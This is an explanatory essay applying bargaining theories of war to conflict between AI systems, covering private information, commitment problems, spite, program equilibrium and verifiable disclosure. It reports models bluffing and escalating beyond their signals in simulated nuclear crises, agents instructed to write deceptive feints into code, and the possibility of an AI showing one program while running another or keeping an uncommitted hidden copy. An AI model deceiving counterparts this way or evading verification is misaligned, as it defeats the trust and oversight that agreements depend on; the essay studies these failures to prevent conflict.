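Optimism can keep the two sides from seeing the bargaining range. Suppose A estimates its chance of winning at 0.6 and B estimates its own at 0.7. With costs of 0.1 each, A insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both. In general, this happens when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + a + b. Since the true probabilities add up to 1, at least one side must be wrong. Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree this way only if they have different information, so we still have to explain why they don't share it.

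### Demanding more at the risk of war

War can also break out when both sides agree about who would win. Suppose p is 0.6 and A's cost is 0.1, as before, but A doesn't know how much B minds fighting. War costs B 0.05 if it is tough and 0.3 if it is soft. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A tough B will let A have up to 0.65, and a soft B up to 0.9. (B accepts if it is indifferent.)

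| A's demand | If B is soft | If B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts: A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | B accepts: A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 |
| 0.9 | B accepts: A gets 0.9, B gets 0.1 | War: A expects 0.5, B expects 0.35 |

A's only sensible demands are 0.65 and 0.9. If A demands less than 0.65, it gives up something that even a tough B would concede. If it demands an amount between 0.65 and 0.9, it risks war with a tough B and still asks for less than a soft B would concede. If it demands more than 0.9, war is certain.

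Let s be the probability that B is soft. The higher demand is better for A if

0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) > 0.65,

which simplifies to s > 0.375. At even odds, A expects 0.7 from demanding 0.9 and only 0.65 from playing safe, so it gambles, and war follows half the time.

Making the higher demand is rational for A, even though A knows that each war destroys 0.15. A soft B concedes an extra 0.25 in response, which more than makes up for A's losses when it has to fight. On average, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.125, for a combined loss of 0.075. If A knew which kind of B it faced, it would demand exactly what that B would concede, and the two would never fight.

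For any costs, A gambles when s is greater than (a + b_tough)/(a + b_soft), as long as the higher demand is less than the whole territory. In the example, this threshold is 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. Raising only A's cost makes it more careful, and at even odds it stops gambling once that cost reaches 0.2. But if all three costs were half as large, the threshold would still be 0.375. Doubling the cost of war for everyone doesn't necessarily make war less likely, because a soft B will then give up more territory to avoid it. Clifton warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable, and greater destructiveness alone may not deter them from fighting.

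Fearon proves a more general result for cases where B's cost can take any value from zero upwards. Under fairly mild assumptions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough. But the model can't predict which disputes will end in war. In the example, A knows that the chance of war is even, but whether war comes depends on B's cost, which A cannot see. *War Is in the Error Term* turns this into a general criticism of Fearon, arguing that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

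The example also depends on the rule that A makes one demand and B cannot reply. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* calls this odd, since real states often reach agreement after several offers and counter-offers. It finds that a model allowing them has equilibria in which the two sides settle peacefully, provided the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. So private information need not lead to war, and it does so in the example because A can gain from making a final demand.

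The effect of private information also depends on what it is about. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold for any order of offers and replies. They found that uncertainty about the other side's costs may do relatively little harm, whereas uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. In the example, any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.65 is acceptable to A and to both kinds of B, so a mediator could propose one without knowing B's cost.

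Suppose instead that war costs each side 0.1 and that B is equally likely to be strong or weak. A's chance of winning is 0.3 against a strong B and 0.9 against a weak one. A strong B expects 0.6 from war, so it will leave A no more than 0.4. But A doesn't know B's strength, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.6 on average and expects 0.5 from war. No single division satisfies A and both kinds of B. The mediator would have to offer a strong B more than a weak one, and a weak B would then claim to be strong.

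### Why the two sides cannot simply tell each other

If A's ignorance causes the war, B could apparently prevent it by telling A what it would fight over. But suppose A lowered its demand from 0.9 to 0.65 whenever B claimed to be tough. A soft B would then get 0.35 for making the claim and only 0.1 for admitting the truth, so both kinds of B would make it. A would learn nothing and would do best to ignore what B said. Fearon proves that when talking costs nothing, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays where it was. (The proof assumes that A does not choose its demand at random.)

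A claim is more believable if making it requires a sacrifice. States make such sacrifices when they build weapons, mobilise troops, sign alliances, support troops abroad, or stake their leaders' reputation at home on standing firm. In the example, a signal for which B gives up less than 0.25 does not show that B is tough, because a soft B gains 0.25 if A believes it is tough. A tough B has no reason to give up anything for a signal, since the lower demand leaves it with 0.35, the same as it would get by fighting. Where signalling is worthwhile, the most effective signals often create a real danger of war, because a tough state fears this danger less than a soft one does. Signalling can therefore increase the risk of war.

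The crisis of July 1914 shows how little plain warnings can achieve. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, its foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The Russian warning was sincere, but Russia would have had the same reason to issue it if it had been bluffing.

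Parties can also gain by hiding their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more than Russia did about its own recently reformed army. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms if the Russians had known what it knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

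Language models already say one thing and do another in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of nuclear crises played by models from several companies. Over 21 games at low levels of escalation, Anthropic's Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time and bluffed 13 per cent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases, and at the highest levels in 60 per cent. An opponent that trusted it because of its early record would have been unprepared for its later escalation. Nothing real was at stake, so the simulations are weak evidence of how AI systems would act in a real conflict, but they show that current models can exploit the gap between signals and intentions.

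### Four causes of conflict

Private information is one of two explanations that Fearon finds convincing. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a peaceful deal but at least one would have an incentive to break it later. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, extend the list to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They give four causes of conflict between rational agents:

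- Private information, which the agents cannot or will not disclose credibly.
- Inability to commit to a peaceful agreement.
- Miscoordination, in which the agents choose strategies that don't fit together, like two friends who each go to their own favourite concert.
- Conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite.

Clifton and colleagues believe this breakdown is exhaustive. They reason that if AGIs fail to avoid conflict, either no outcome exists that all of them prefer to fighting, or one exists and they cannot reach it. The first corresponds to conflict-seeking preferences. In the second, some agent may lack information or be unable to rely on another's promise. If neither problem is present and they fight anyway, their strategies must have failed to match.

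This is close to a proof for expected-utility maximisers, which are agents that choose whatever gives them the highest average payoff given their beliefs. It works partly because miscoordination covers whatever the other categories leave out. If fully informed agents that can make binding commitments still fight, that counts as miscoordination almost by definition, and one still has to explain why their strategies didn't match. Indivisible stakes don't need their own category, because the parties can allocate them by lottery if they can commit to the result.

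The list is less complete for other kinds of agent. Clifton warns in an earlier research agenda that some AI systems, and systems with humans in the loop, may follow a messy collection of rules of thumb that no utility function captures well. Two such systems could reach different conclusions about who would win from the same evidence. Fearon calls this bounded rationality and leaves it out of his theory, though he suspects that it causes more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If rational leaders disagreed because of secrets, they should become less confident of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way.

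He also treats each state as a single actor, although its leaders may benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. One can fit this into the model by counting only the leaders' losses. If A's leaders lose nothing from fighting, a is zero and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7. The range disappears only if A's leaders gain at least as much from the fighting itself as B loses from it. The same could apply to a company or government that sends an AI system into a conflict whose damage falls on others.

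### Agents that want conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means the agent wants this for its own sake. An agent that punishes a cheat to deter cheating isn't spiteful in this sense, but one that would punish even if nobody could learn of it might be.

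A small change to Fearon's model shows what spite does to bargaining. Suppose each side values an outcome at its own result minus w times the other side's result, so that w measures how spiteful it is. With p = 0.6, costs of 0.1 and w = 0.5, A prefers a share x to war if

x − 0.5(1 − x) > 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3,

or x > 0.567. Without spite, A would have accepted anything above 0.5. If B is equally spiteful, it concedes at most 0.633, and the bargaining range shrinks to a third of its former width. At w = 1 for both sides, it disappears. Each then minds the other's gain as much as it values its own, and they have nothing left to bargain over.

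If w_A and w_B are the two levels of spite, the general width is

(a + b)(1 − w_A w_B) / [(1 + w_A)(1 + w_B)].

If B is not spiteful, w_B is zero and some bargain always remains, however spiteful A is. So in this model one spiteful agent cannot make war unavoidable by itself. But its spite narrows the range of possible bargains, so private information can more easily lead to war.

The same calculation shows a possible drawback of removing spite, because a spiteful A has to be given at least 0.567, while an A without spite will accept 0.5. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* acknowledges that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they think is less spiteful, but expects the effect to be small because other agents will often know too little about an AI's spite to adjust their behaviour. It considers reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm. Punishment raises a similar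 difficulty. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find policies that avoid teaching AI systems to be vengeful but leave them able to deter others.

Risk-seeking could have a similar effect. Suppose that each side values a share of the territory at the square of its size, so that half is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. War is still worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, but A now needs a guaranteed share of at least 0.71 to do as well as it would by fighting, and B needs 0.55. No division gives both of them enough. They could still agree on a lottery that gives A the whole territory with probability 0.6 and B the whole territory otherwise, which would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Both would prefer this lottery to war, provided that each trusted the other to accept losing.

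Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AI companies consider training systems to have the opposite preference, an aversion to risk, so that a system with the wrong goals would prefer a reliable payment for cooperating to an uncertain rebellion. This works roughly as long as the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in rebelling. It fails for a system that is almost certain to win.

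Clifton and colleagues consider research on where conflict-seeking preferences come from one of the two most promising directions for technical work. Even if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, fairly crude changes to its training might keep it from becoming spiteful or risk-seeking. Whether this would work depends on how much the habits an AI acquires early in training persist, which the Center on Long-Term Risk treats as an open question.

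### Would a shared forecast prevent the war?

One could object that this underestimates very capable agents, since two excellent reasoners with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of who would win. Fearon cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that they cannot hold different estimates of an event's probability when it is common knowledge between them that their estimates differ. Two advanced AI systems could therefore pool what they know, forecast the war accurately and divide the stakes accordingly. Powell's simulator would be a practical way to do this.

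The objection is a good one for wars caused by poor reasoning. If Fearon is right that bounded rationality explains many disagreements about military strength, better forecasters would have avoided some of the wars that people have fought.

But in the example of the tough and soft B, the two sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6, and they still fight half the time when B is equally likely to be either type. A is uncertain how bad war would be for B, which depends partly on how much B cares about the stakes. A can't learn this from a forecast of who would win. A also wouldn't agree to use the simulator, because it would get 0.6 on average from a simulated war, compared with 0.65 from the safe demand and 0.7 from the risky one. Both sides would do better with the simulator than with a certain war, but A expects to do better still by making either demand.

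A party may also be uncertain about what its rival would do with its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) inverts Fearon's signalling games to study states that compete over powerful AI. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it would use that advantage to violate state B's sovereignty. B has to decide beforehand whether to start a preventive conflict. If A is restrained, it wants to prove it, but an aggressive A would also want to appear restrained. Even if both states agreed about who would win a war at every stage, B would still not know whether it was safe to wait.

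Even a forecast of military strength needs accurate inputs, and each side has reasons to withhold or distort its own. If Japan had had a perfect forecaster in 1904, Russia still could not have checked the forecast unless Japan revealed its plans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that these bargaining failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default. If both sides became more intelligent, each would be better at seeing through bluffs but also better at bluffing.

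Clifton and colleagues accept that agents could avoid some kinds of conflict if they were good enough at making credible commitments and disclosing private information. A tough B that could prove its toughness would get the lower demand, and there would be no war. Relying on this assumes that agents develop these abilities before they get into a serious dispute, and that using them doesn't expose them to attack. Even then, agents could fight out of spite or because they insisted on different agreements.

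## Could AI systems prevent conflict by binding themselves and disclosing what they know?

Two agents with no secrets from each other can still go to war if neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. Computer programs might be better at binding themselves than governments, because another party can read a program before it runs. Game theorists have proved that agents able to bind themselves and disclose what they know could settle any dispute in which everyone would prefer some agreement to fighting. The proofs assume that each side can check what the other has committed to, which is hard when an AI system may run code other than what it shows.

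### War without secrets

Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the victor takes both prizes. War costs each side 0.1 whenever it happens. B is growing stronger, and both sides know that A would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year. Next year B will make an offer that A can accept or reject by fighting. A can work out what to do by starting from the end:

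1. Next year, a war over the remaining prize would give A 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. B will therefore offer A 0.1, and A will accept.
2. This year, B can give A the whole prize at most, so waiting is worth no more than 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to A.
3. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

A attacks, and B's expected payoff is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would have done better if B had given A this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's, leaving A with 1.4 and B with 0.6. B would gladly promise this, but next year A will be too weak to get more than 0.1 by fighting, so B will have no reason to give A the other 0.3. A knows this in advance. A war that a declining power starts for this reason is called a preventive war.

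Making war more costly does little to prevent it. If the cost to each side doubles to 0.2, fighting now is worth 1.2 to A, but waiting is worth only 1, because A's threat to fight next year is also weaker. A attacks at any cost below 0.4. The size of the shift in power matters more. At the original cost of 0.1, if A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, waiting would be worth up to 1.3 and A would have no reason to attack.

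*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for cases like this. Peaceful bargaining must fail if the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than war would destroy. In the example, B can secure 0.5 by fighting this year and 0.7 by fighting next year. This rise of 0.2 exactly equals what war destroys, so the example is borderline, and A attacks only because B makes next year's offer. If A made it, A could hold out for 0.3 and would be indifferent between waiting and fighting. If A's chance of winning fell to 0.1, A would attack no matter who made the offer.

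Powell argues that the same mechanism explains two other kinds of war. One comes from the advantage of striking first. If whoever attacks first wins a territory worth 1 with probability 0.7, and war costs each side 0.1, then each side expects 0.6 from a surprise attack. No division of the territory gives both sides that much. The other kind comes from concessions that shift power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis, because the side that receives them can then demand more.

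Powell thinks political scientists have relied too much on private information to explain war. After several years of fighting, the two sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength well. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. In the 1930s, Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions they hoped would satisfy him. But Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more, because it grew confident that he wanted more than it would ever concede.

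When a shift in power keeps two sides from credibly committing to a deal, better information would not prevent war. This matters for AI because its capabilities change quickly. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to artificial general intelligence and argues that commitment problems, which shifts in power can cause, are especially likely between AI systems and humans.

### After the simulated war

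Powell also argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two countries that cannot divide a territory can still find an agreement that both prefer to fighting, as the simulated war described earlier shows.

Whichever side loses in the simulator will go to war unless something holds it to the result. Suppose again that A would win a real war with probability 0.6 and that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The loser gets nothing by accepting the simulator's result, but can expect 0.5 from fighting if it is A, or 0.3 if it is B. Powell compares this to arbitration between two firms, which saves them the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot then go to court. He concludes that there are two broad rationalist explanations for war, information problems and commitment problems, where Fearon had listed three.

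Clifton uses the simulated war to make the same point, but in his version each country can only surrender or fight the simulated war. By leaving out the option of a real war, he assumes that the countries have already solved the commitment problem.

### Programs that read each other

Parties that expect to deal with each other again can enforce promises by retaliating. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out that this does not help with a nuclear war, which is fought only once. They describe several other ways to achieve cooperation, including one that relies on AI agents' ability to read each other's code.

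Their example is two charitable funds, each with a final $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000 units from the combined $20,000. If both clean up their own towns, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to climate charities, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds spend the money at home.

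Now suppose each fund submits a program that chooses for it after reading the other program's source code. Both funds could submit a program that gives to climate charities if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise spends the money at home. The programs match, so the funds cooperate. A fund that submitted anything else would get at most 30,000, because the other fund would spend its money at home. Neither fund can gain by changing its program, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the funds play only once. Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in a 2004 paper, and other game theorists had found the same solution as early as the 1980s.

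The solution is fragile because the programs have to match exactly. Two funds that wrote their software separately would fail to cooperate even if both wanted to. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A simpler one, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, so both cooperate. A fund that always spent its money at home would average 30,200 against this program, compared with 40,000 if it cooperated.

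A theorem by Adam Kalai and three colleagues (2010) extends the idea beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), it implies that agents can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. This holds if the agents have no private information, can make their commitments conditional on each other's, and can base their choices on the same random draw. Conditional commitments would have prevented the war between A and B, because B could have bound itself to pay A 0.4 next year on condition that A bound itself not to attack. The countries with the simulator could likewise have bound themselves to accept its result. The theorem doesn't determine which agreement the parties will choose, and A and B could have settled on anything from 1.3 to 1.5 for A.

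### Disclosure with conditions attached

In simple cases, agents that can prove their private information will disclose it. An agent in a strong position shows its evidence, so others assume that an agent that stays silent is weak, and soon nobody gains by staying silent. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if the proof also reveals something else that an opponent could use.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. The paper's model uses symbols, but the numbers here come from the earlier example, in which B was equally likely to be strong or weak and A's chance of winning was 0.3 against a strong B and 0.9 against a weak one. A strong B will concede up to 0.4 of the territory, and a weak B will concede all of it. If A can make only one demand, it asks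 for everything. It then gets 1 from a weak B and 0.2 from a war with a strong one, an average of 0.6.

A strong B could avoid the war by letting inspectors in, since A would then demand only 0.4, leaving B with 0.6. But the inspectors would also find the weak point, which A could exploit in a sneak attack. If the attack lowered B's payoff by 0.2, to 0.4, B would do worse than the 0.6 it expects from war, so B keeps the inspectors out and fights.

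DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each party make both its disclosure and its actions conditional on what the others have committed to. In the example, B opens its bases only if A is already bound not to attack the weak point and to settle the dispute by a lottery with the true odds. If B is strong, it then gets 0.7 on average and A gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than from war. If B is weak, it gets 0.1 and A gets 0.9, again 0.1 more each. Before it knows B's strength, A expects 0.6 from this arrangement, the same as it could otherwise expect from demanding everything. But if B has also bound itself to fight unless A accepts, A can expect only 0.5 from refusing.

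In the general model, each party chooses a commitment device, meaning a rule that reads the other parties' devices and then decides what to reveal and what to do. The main theorem uses a device that works as follows:

- If all the other parties have chosen the agreed device, it reveals its owner's private information to them and carries out its part of the agreement.
- If one party has chosen something else, it still shares its information with the others but tells that party nothing, and joins the others in punishing it.

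The model assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, that they can all observe a random signal they trust, and that disclosures can be verified. A party can therefore stay silent but cannot lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the parties can then reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each party, whatever its private information, at least as much as that party could expect while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones that are impossible when a weak B can claim to be strong. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for parties that cannot prove what they know, so the agreements in her theorem must give no party a reason to lie.

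Like the first program for the two funds, these devices cooperate only with exact counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a program that simulates the other programs, following Oesterheld's design. It is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates or discloses unconditionally. If the probability of this is 1 per cent, a player who exploits it can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. No program has access to its depth in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could cooperate whenever another program was simulating it and defect in the real game.

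### Contracts between learning agents

All of this is theory. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tests whether agents trained by reinforcement learning would actually use binding agreements. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward from one agent to another depending on what they do. If no other agent vetoes it, the contract applies for the rest of the game. The agents can still choose any action, but they cannot avoid the payments.

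The table shows the Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the first defects | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Only the second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, each player does best to cooperate whatever the other does. Both players accept it because the alternative is mutual defection. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, in games where the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, selfish agents always end up maximising their total reward. (The proof rules out equilibria that depend on threats an agent would not carry out.)

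They trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, Harvest, Cleanup, and a traffic game in which slow cars delay an ambulance. In Cleanup, an agent could propose a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste that another agent removed. For comparison, they also trained ordinary selfish agents, agents that could give each other rewards without a contract, and a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise the total reward.

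In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts produced full cooperation at all three group sizes. Standard training with contracts did less well in the larger Cleanup groups, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. With this method, contracts did at least as well as the single controller in nearly every version of Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and ordinary selfish agents did best. The controller is a weaker benchmark than it sounds, because it is hard to train when it has to choose eight agents' actions at once.

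Christoffersen and colleagues designed the contracts for each game by hand and left the agents only one number to choose, such as the price of removing waste. They also made enforcement automatic. Firms could get similar enforcement from a court or an automated payment system. Two states, or two AI systems that no court can control, would first need a way to enforce payment.

The agent that proposes the contract takes the whole gain. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma also demands a fee of 1 for the contract. The other player pays it and ends up with −2, the same as under mutual defection, while the proposer gets 0. In the general proof, too, the other agents are indifferent between accepting and rejecting the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues recognise that this can be unfair. Sharing the right to propose doesn't solve the problem, because the outcome may be inefficient with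 two or more proposers. Limiting the payments may also reduce the total payoff.

The contract therefore removes the incentive to defect but gives an advantage to whichever agent proposes it. Two equally strong agents could agree that they need a contract and still fight over who gets to propose it.

### Language models as readers of code

Program equilibrium depends on agents understanding each other's programs, and language models can now often do this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, o4-mini was still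 right 84.2 per cent of the time, so it was not just recognising names such as "tit-for-tat". Models were less accurate when the strategies included random choices, as Oesterheld's program does.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. Each program received the other's code as input. After ten rounds of play, each agent could read the other's program and revise its own, and they did this ten times. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they did not score much higher than their opponents.

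This is encouraging because earlier evidence was worse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention a study in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to reach cooperative equilibria. But misreading about one short program in eight is a high error rate for a treaty. The agents also had no reason to doubt what they read, because the researchers ran exactly the programs the agents had exchanged. And the agents did not have to read each other's neural networks, which are far larger and much harder to interpret than a page of Python.

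### Checking that the code shown is the code that runs

An AI system negotiating with a rival could show it one program and run another. It could also run the program it showed but keep a second copy of itself elsewhere, free of any commitment. In the two-year example, A needs to know which program will control B's army next year, when B will be stronger and have a reason to replace the program that pays.

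The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose B's program promises A 0.4 next year, and A thinks there is a probability v that this program will still be in charge. Otherwise A expects the usual 0.1. Waiting is then worth

1 + 0.4v + 0.1(1 − v) = 1.1 + 0.3v,

which reaches 1.3, the value of attacking now, when v is two-thirds. B could offer more, but it would rather fight than pay more than 0.5. Even at 0.5, A has to consider the commitment at least as likely to be real as not. Below that, no promise that B would be willing to keep can prevent the war.

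DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that their scheme requires more transparency and commitment than human institutions or AI systems have. They also point out that sharing source code may reveal the secrets that an agent wants to disclose only under certain conditions. One remedy is to keep the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information, and to share only the strategy code. Another is for the agents to put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other completely but can report only what each agent's device allows. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents must then trust the box instead of each other, and they still have to know that the copies are genuine.

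A neural network's commitments are harder to check because they may be spread across millions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained separately will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. The developers would have to do this well before a crisis, even though they may be rival companies or states.

Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a more gradual method, based on nuclear disarmament, in which the parties take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. Software agents could do this by alternately adding lines of code that rule out some strategies. No party has to rely on a single large promise. However, at every stage each party must have more to gain from continuing than from stopping, and there isn't always a sequence of steps that achieves this.

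### Too early or too complex

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that very advanced AI systems might solve many of these problems. An AI could let rivals examine copies of itself until they were satisfied, or join a rival in building a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why this might not prevent conflict:

- Building a more transparent successor could take time and resources, and an agent that stopped to do it might fall dangerously far behind its rivals.
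- AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could redesign themselves or inspect each other's workings. In that case they would be little better than humans at making credible promises.
- Some agents might be too complex to disclose what matters. If the only way to find out how willing an agent was to fight was to run expensive simulations of it, no short proof would convince a rival.

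The two-year example suggests that the early period is the most dangerous. The case for preventive war is strongest when power is shifting fast, and if AI progress causes the shift, the systems will be new and their methods of commitment largely untested. A method that B perfects next year also won't help if A attacks this year. The third reason may apply mainly in the far future, since the example Clifton and colleagues give is a conflict between whole civilisations of AI systems.

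### Promises and threats

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose A could do 0.3 worth of damage to B but would lose 0.1 itself by doing so, and A demands 0.2 to leave B alone. If A cannot commit, B can safely refuse, because A would lose 0.1 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat afterwards. If A can bind itself visibly, B does better to give up 0.2 than to lose 0.3.

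Some targets will refuse, perhaps because they have committed themselves never to give in. If r is the probability of a refusal, A expects to gain

0.2(1 − r) − 0.1r = 0.2 − 0.3r

from making the threat, which is positive as long as r is below two-thirds. At even odds, A expects to gain 0.05, while half of all threats end with A and B losing 0.4 between them. Before A could commit, it would not have made the threat and nobody would have lost anything.

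This is why Clifton and colleagues are unsure whether developers should try to make AI systems better at committing. Perfect commitment and disclosure might in principle eliminate the wars that come from broken promises and private information. But a partial improvement could lead agents to carry out more threats and cause greater losses overall. It would also give them more chances to commit to demands that cannot all be met.

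Courts enforce contracts, but, as Clifton's research agenda notes, they typically won't let someone who makes a threat arrange to be locked up for failing to carry it out. A technology that binds an AI system to its own code would enforce both promises and threats unless someone designed it to refuse threats. Transparency can discourage dangerous commitments or encourage them. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device in time to object, but a driver in Chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. Clifton leaves open when each effect occurs.

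## How can agents that both want an agreement fail to reach one?

Two AI systems could know everything relevant about each other, be able to bind themselves to any agreement they reached, and still end up in a conflict that neither wanted. This can happen if several agreements are better for both than fighting and each system insists on a different one. To avoid conflict, they have to settle on the same agreement. Game theorists use the term equilibrium selection for how players arrive at one equilibrium when a game has several.

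### Three fair answers to one game

When Bach or Stravinsky treats both friends alike, a coin toss is the obvious compromise. Stastny and colleagues change the payoffs so that it no longer is:

| | Second goes to Bach | Second goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes to Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The first friend still prefers Bach and the second Stravinsky. To choose impartially, they could use a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for the whole group. Three well-known rules give three different answers:

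- The utilitarian rule adds up the payoffs. Bach scores 5 and Stravinsky 4, so the friends go to Bach.
- The egalitarian rule looks at the lower payoff. Bach scores 1 and Stravinsky 2, so they go to Stravinsky.
- The Nash rule multiplies the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement, which here is 0. If the friends go to Bach with probability q, they average 2 + 2q and 2 − q, and the product is 4 + 2q − 2q². This is largest when q is one half. A coin toss gives them 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 at either concert.

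These rules do exclude some outcomes. If the two concerts had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), both would be efficient, but no impartial rule would select the second. In the game above, however, each answer follows from a reasonable principle.

Two friends who choose a concert by different rules can fail to meet. If the first is a utilitarian and the second an egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing. The same happens if they swap rules, even though each then goes to the concert the other prefers, so the failure doesn't require selfishness. If the first always goes to Bach and the second tosses a coin, they meet half the time, and their average payoffs are 2 and 0.5, respectively.

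Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers have separately trained systems on inconsistent welfare functions. Two companies could each pick a defensible rule for their negotiating systems and not discover that the rules conflict until the systems negotiate with each other. The companies could agree on a rule beforehand, but if they already knew which side of the game each would be on, choosing the rule would amount to bargaining over the outcome.

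### Costlier crashes, fewer crashes

How much damage this does depends on how the players deal with their uncertainty about each other. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, they deal with it well. Keep the earlier payoffs of 1 for driving on alone and −2 for swerving alone, but let a crash cost C instead of 10, and let d be the probability that the other driver drives on. Swerving and driving on are then equally good when

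−2d = (1 − d) − Cd,

which gives d = 1/(C − 1).

| Cost of a crash to each driver | Chance that each drives on | Chance of a crash | Each driver's expected loss from crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/81 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 1/99 | 1/9,801 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1/999 | 1/998,001 | 0.001 |

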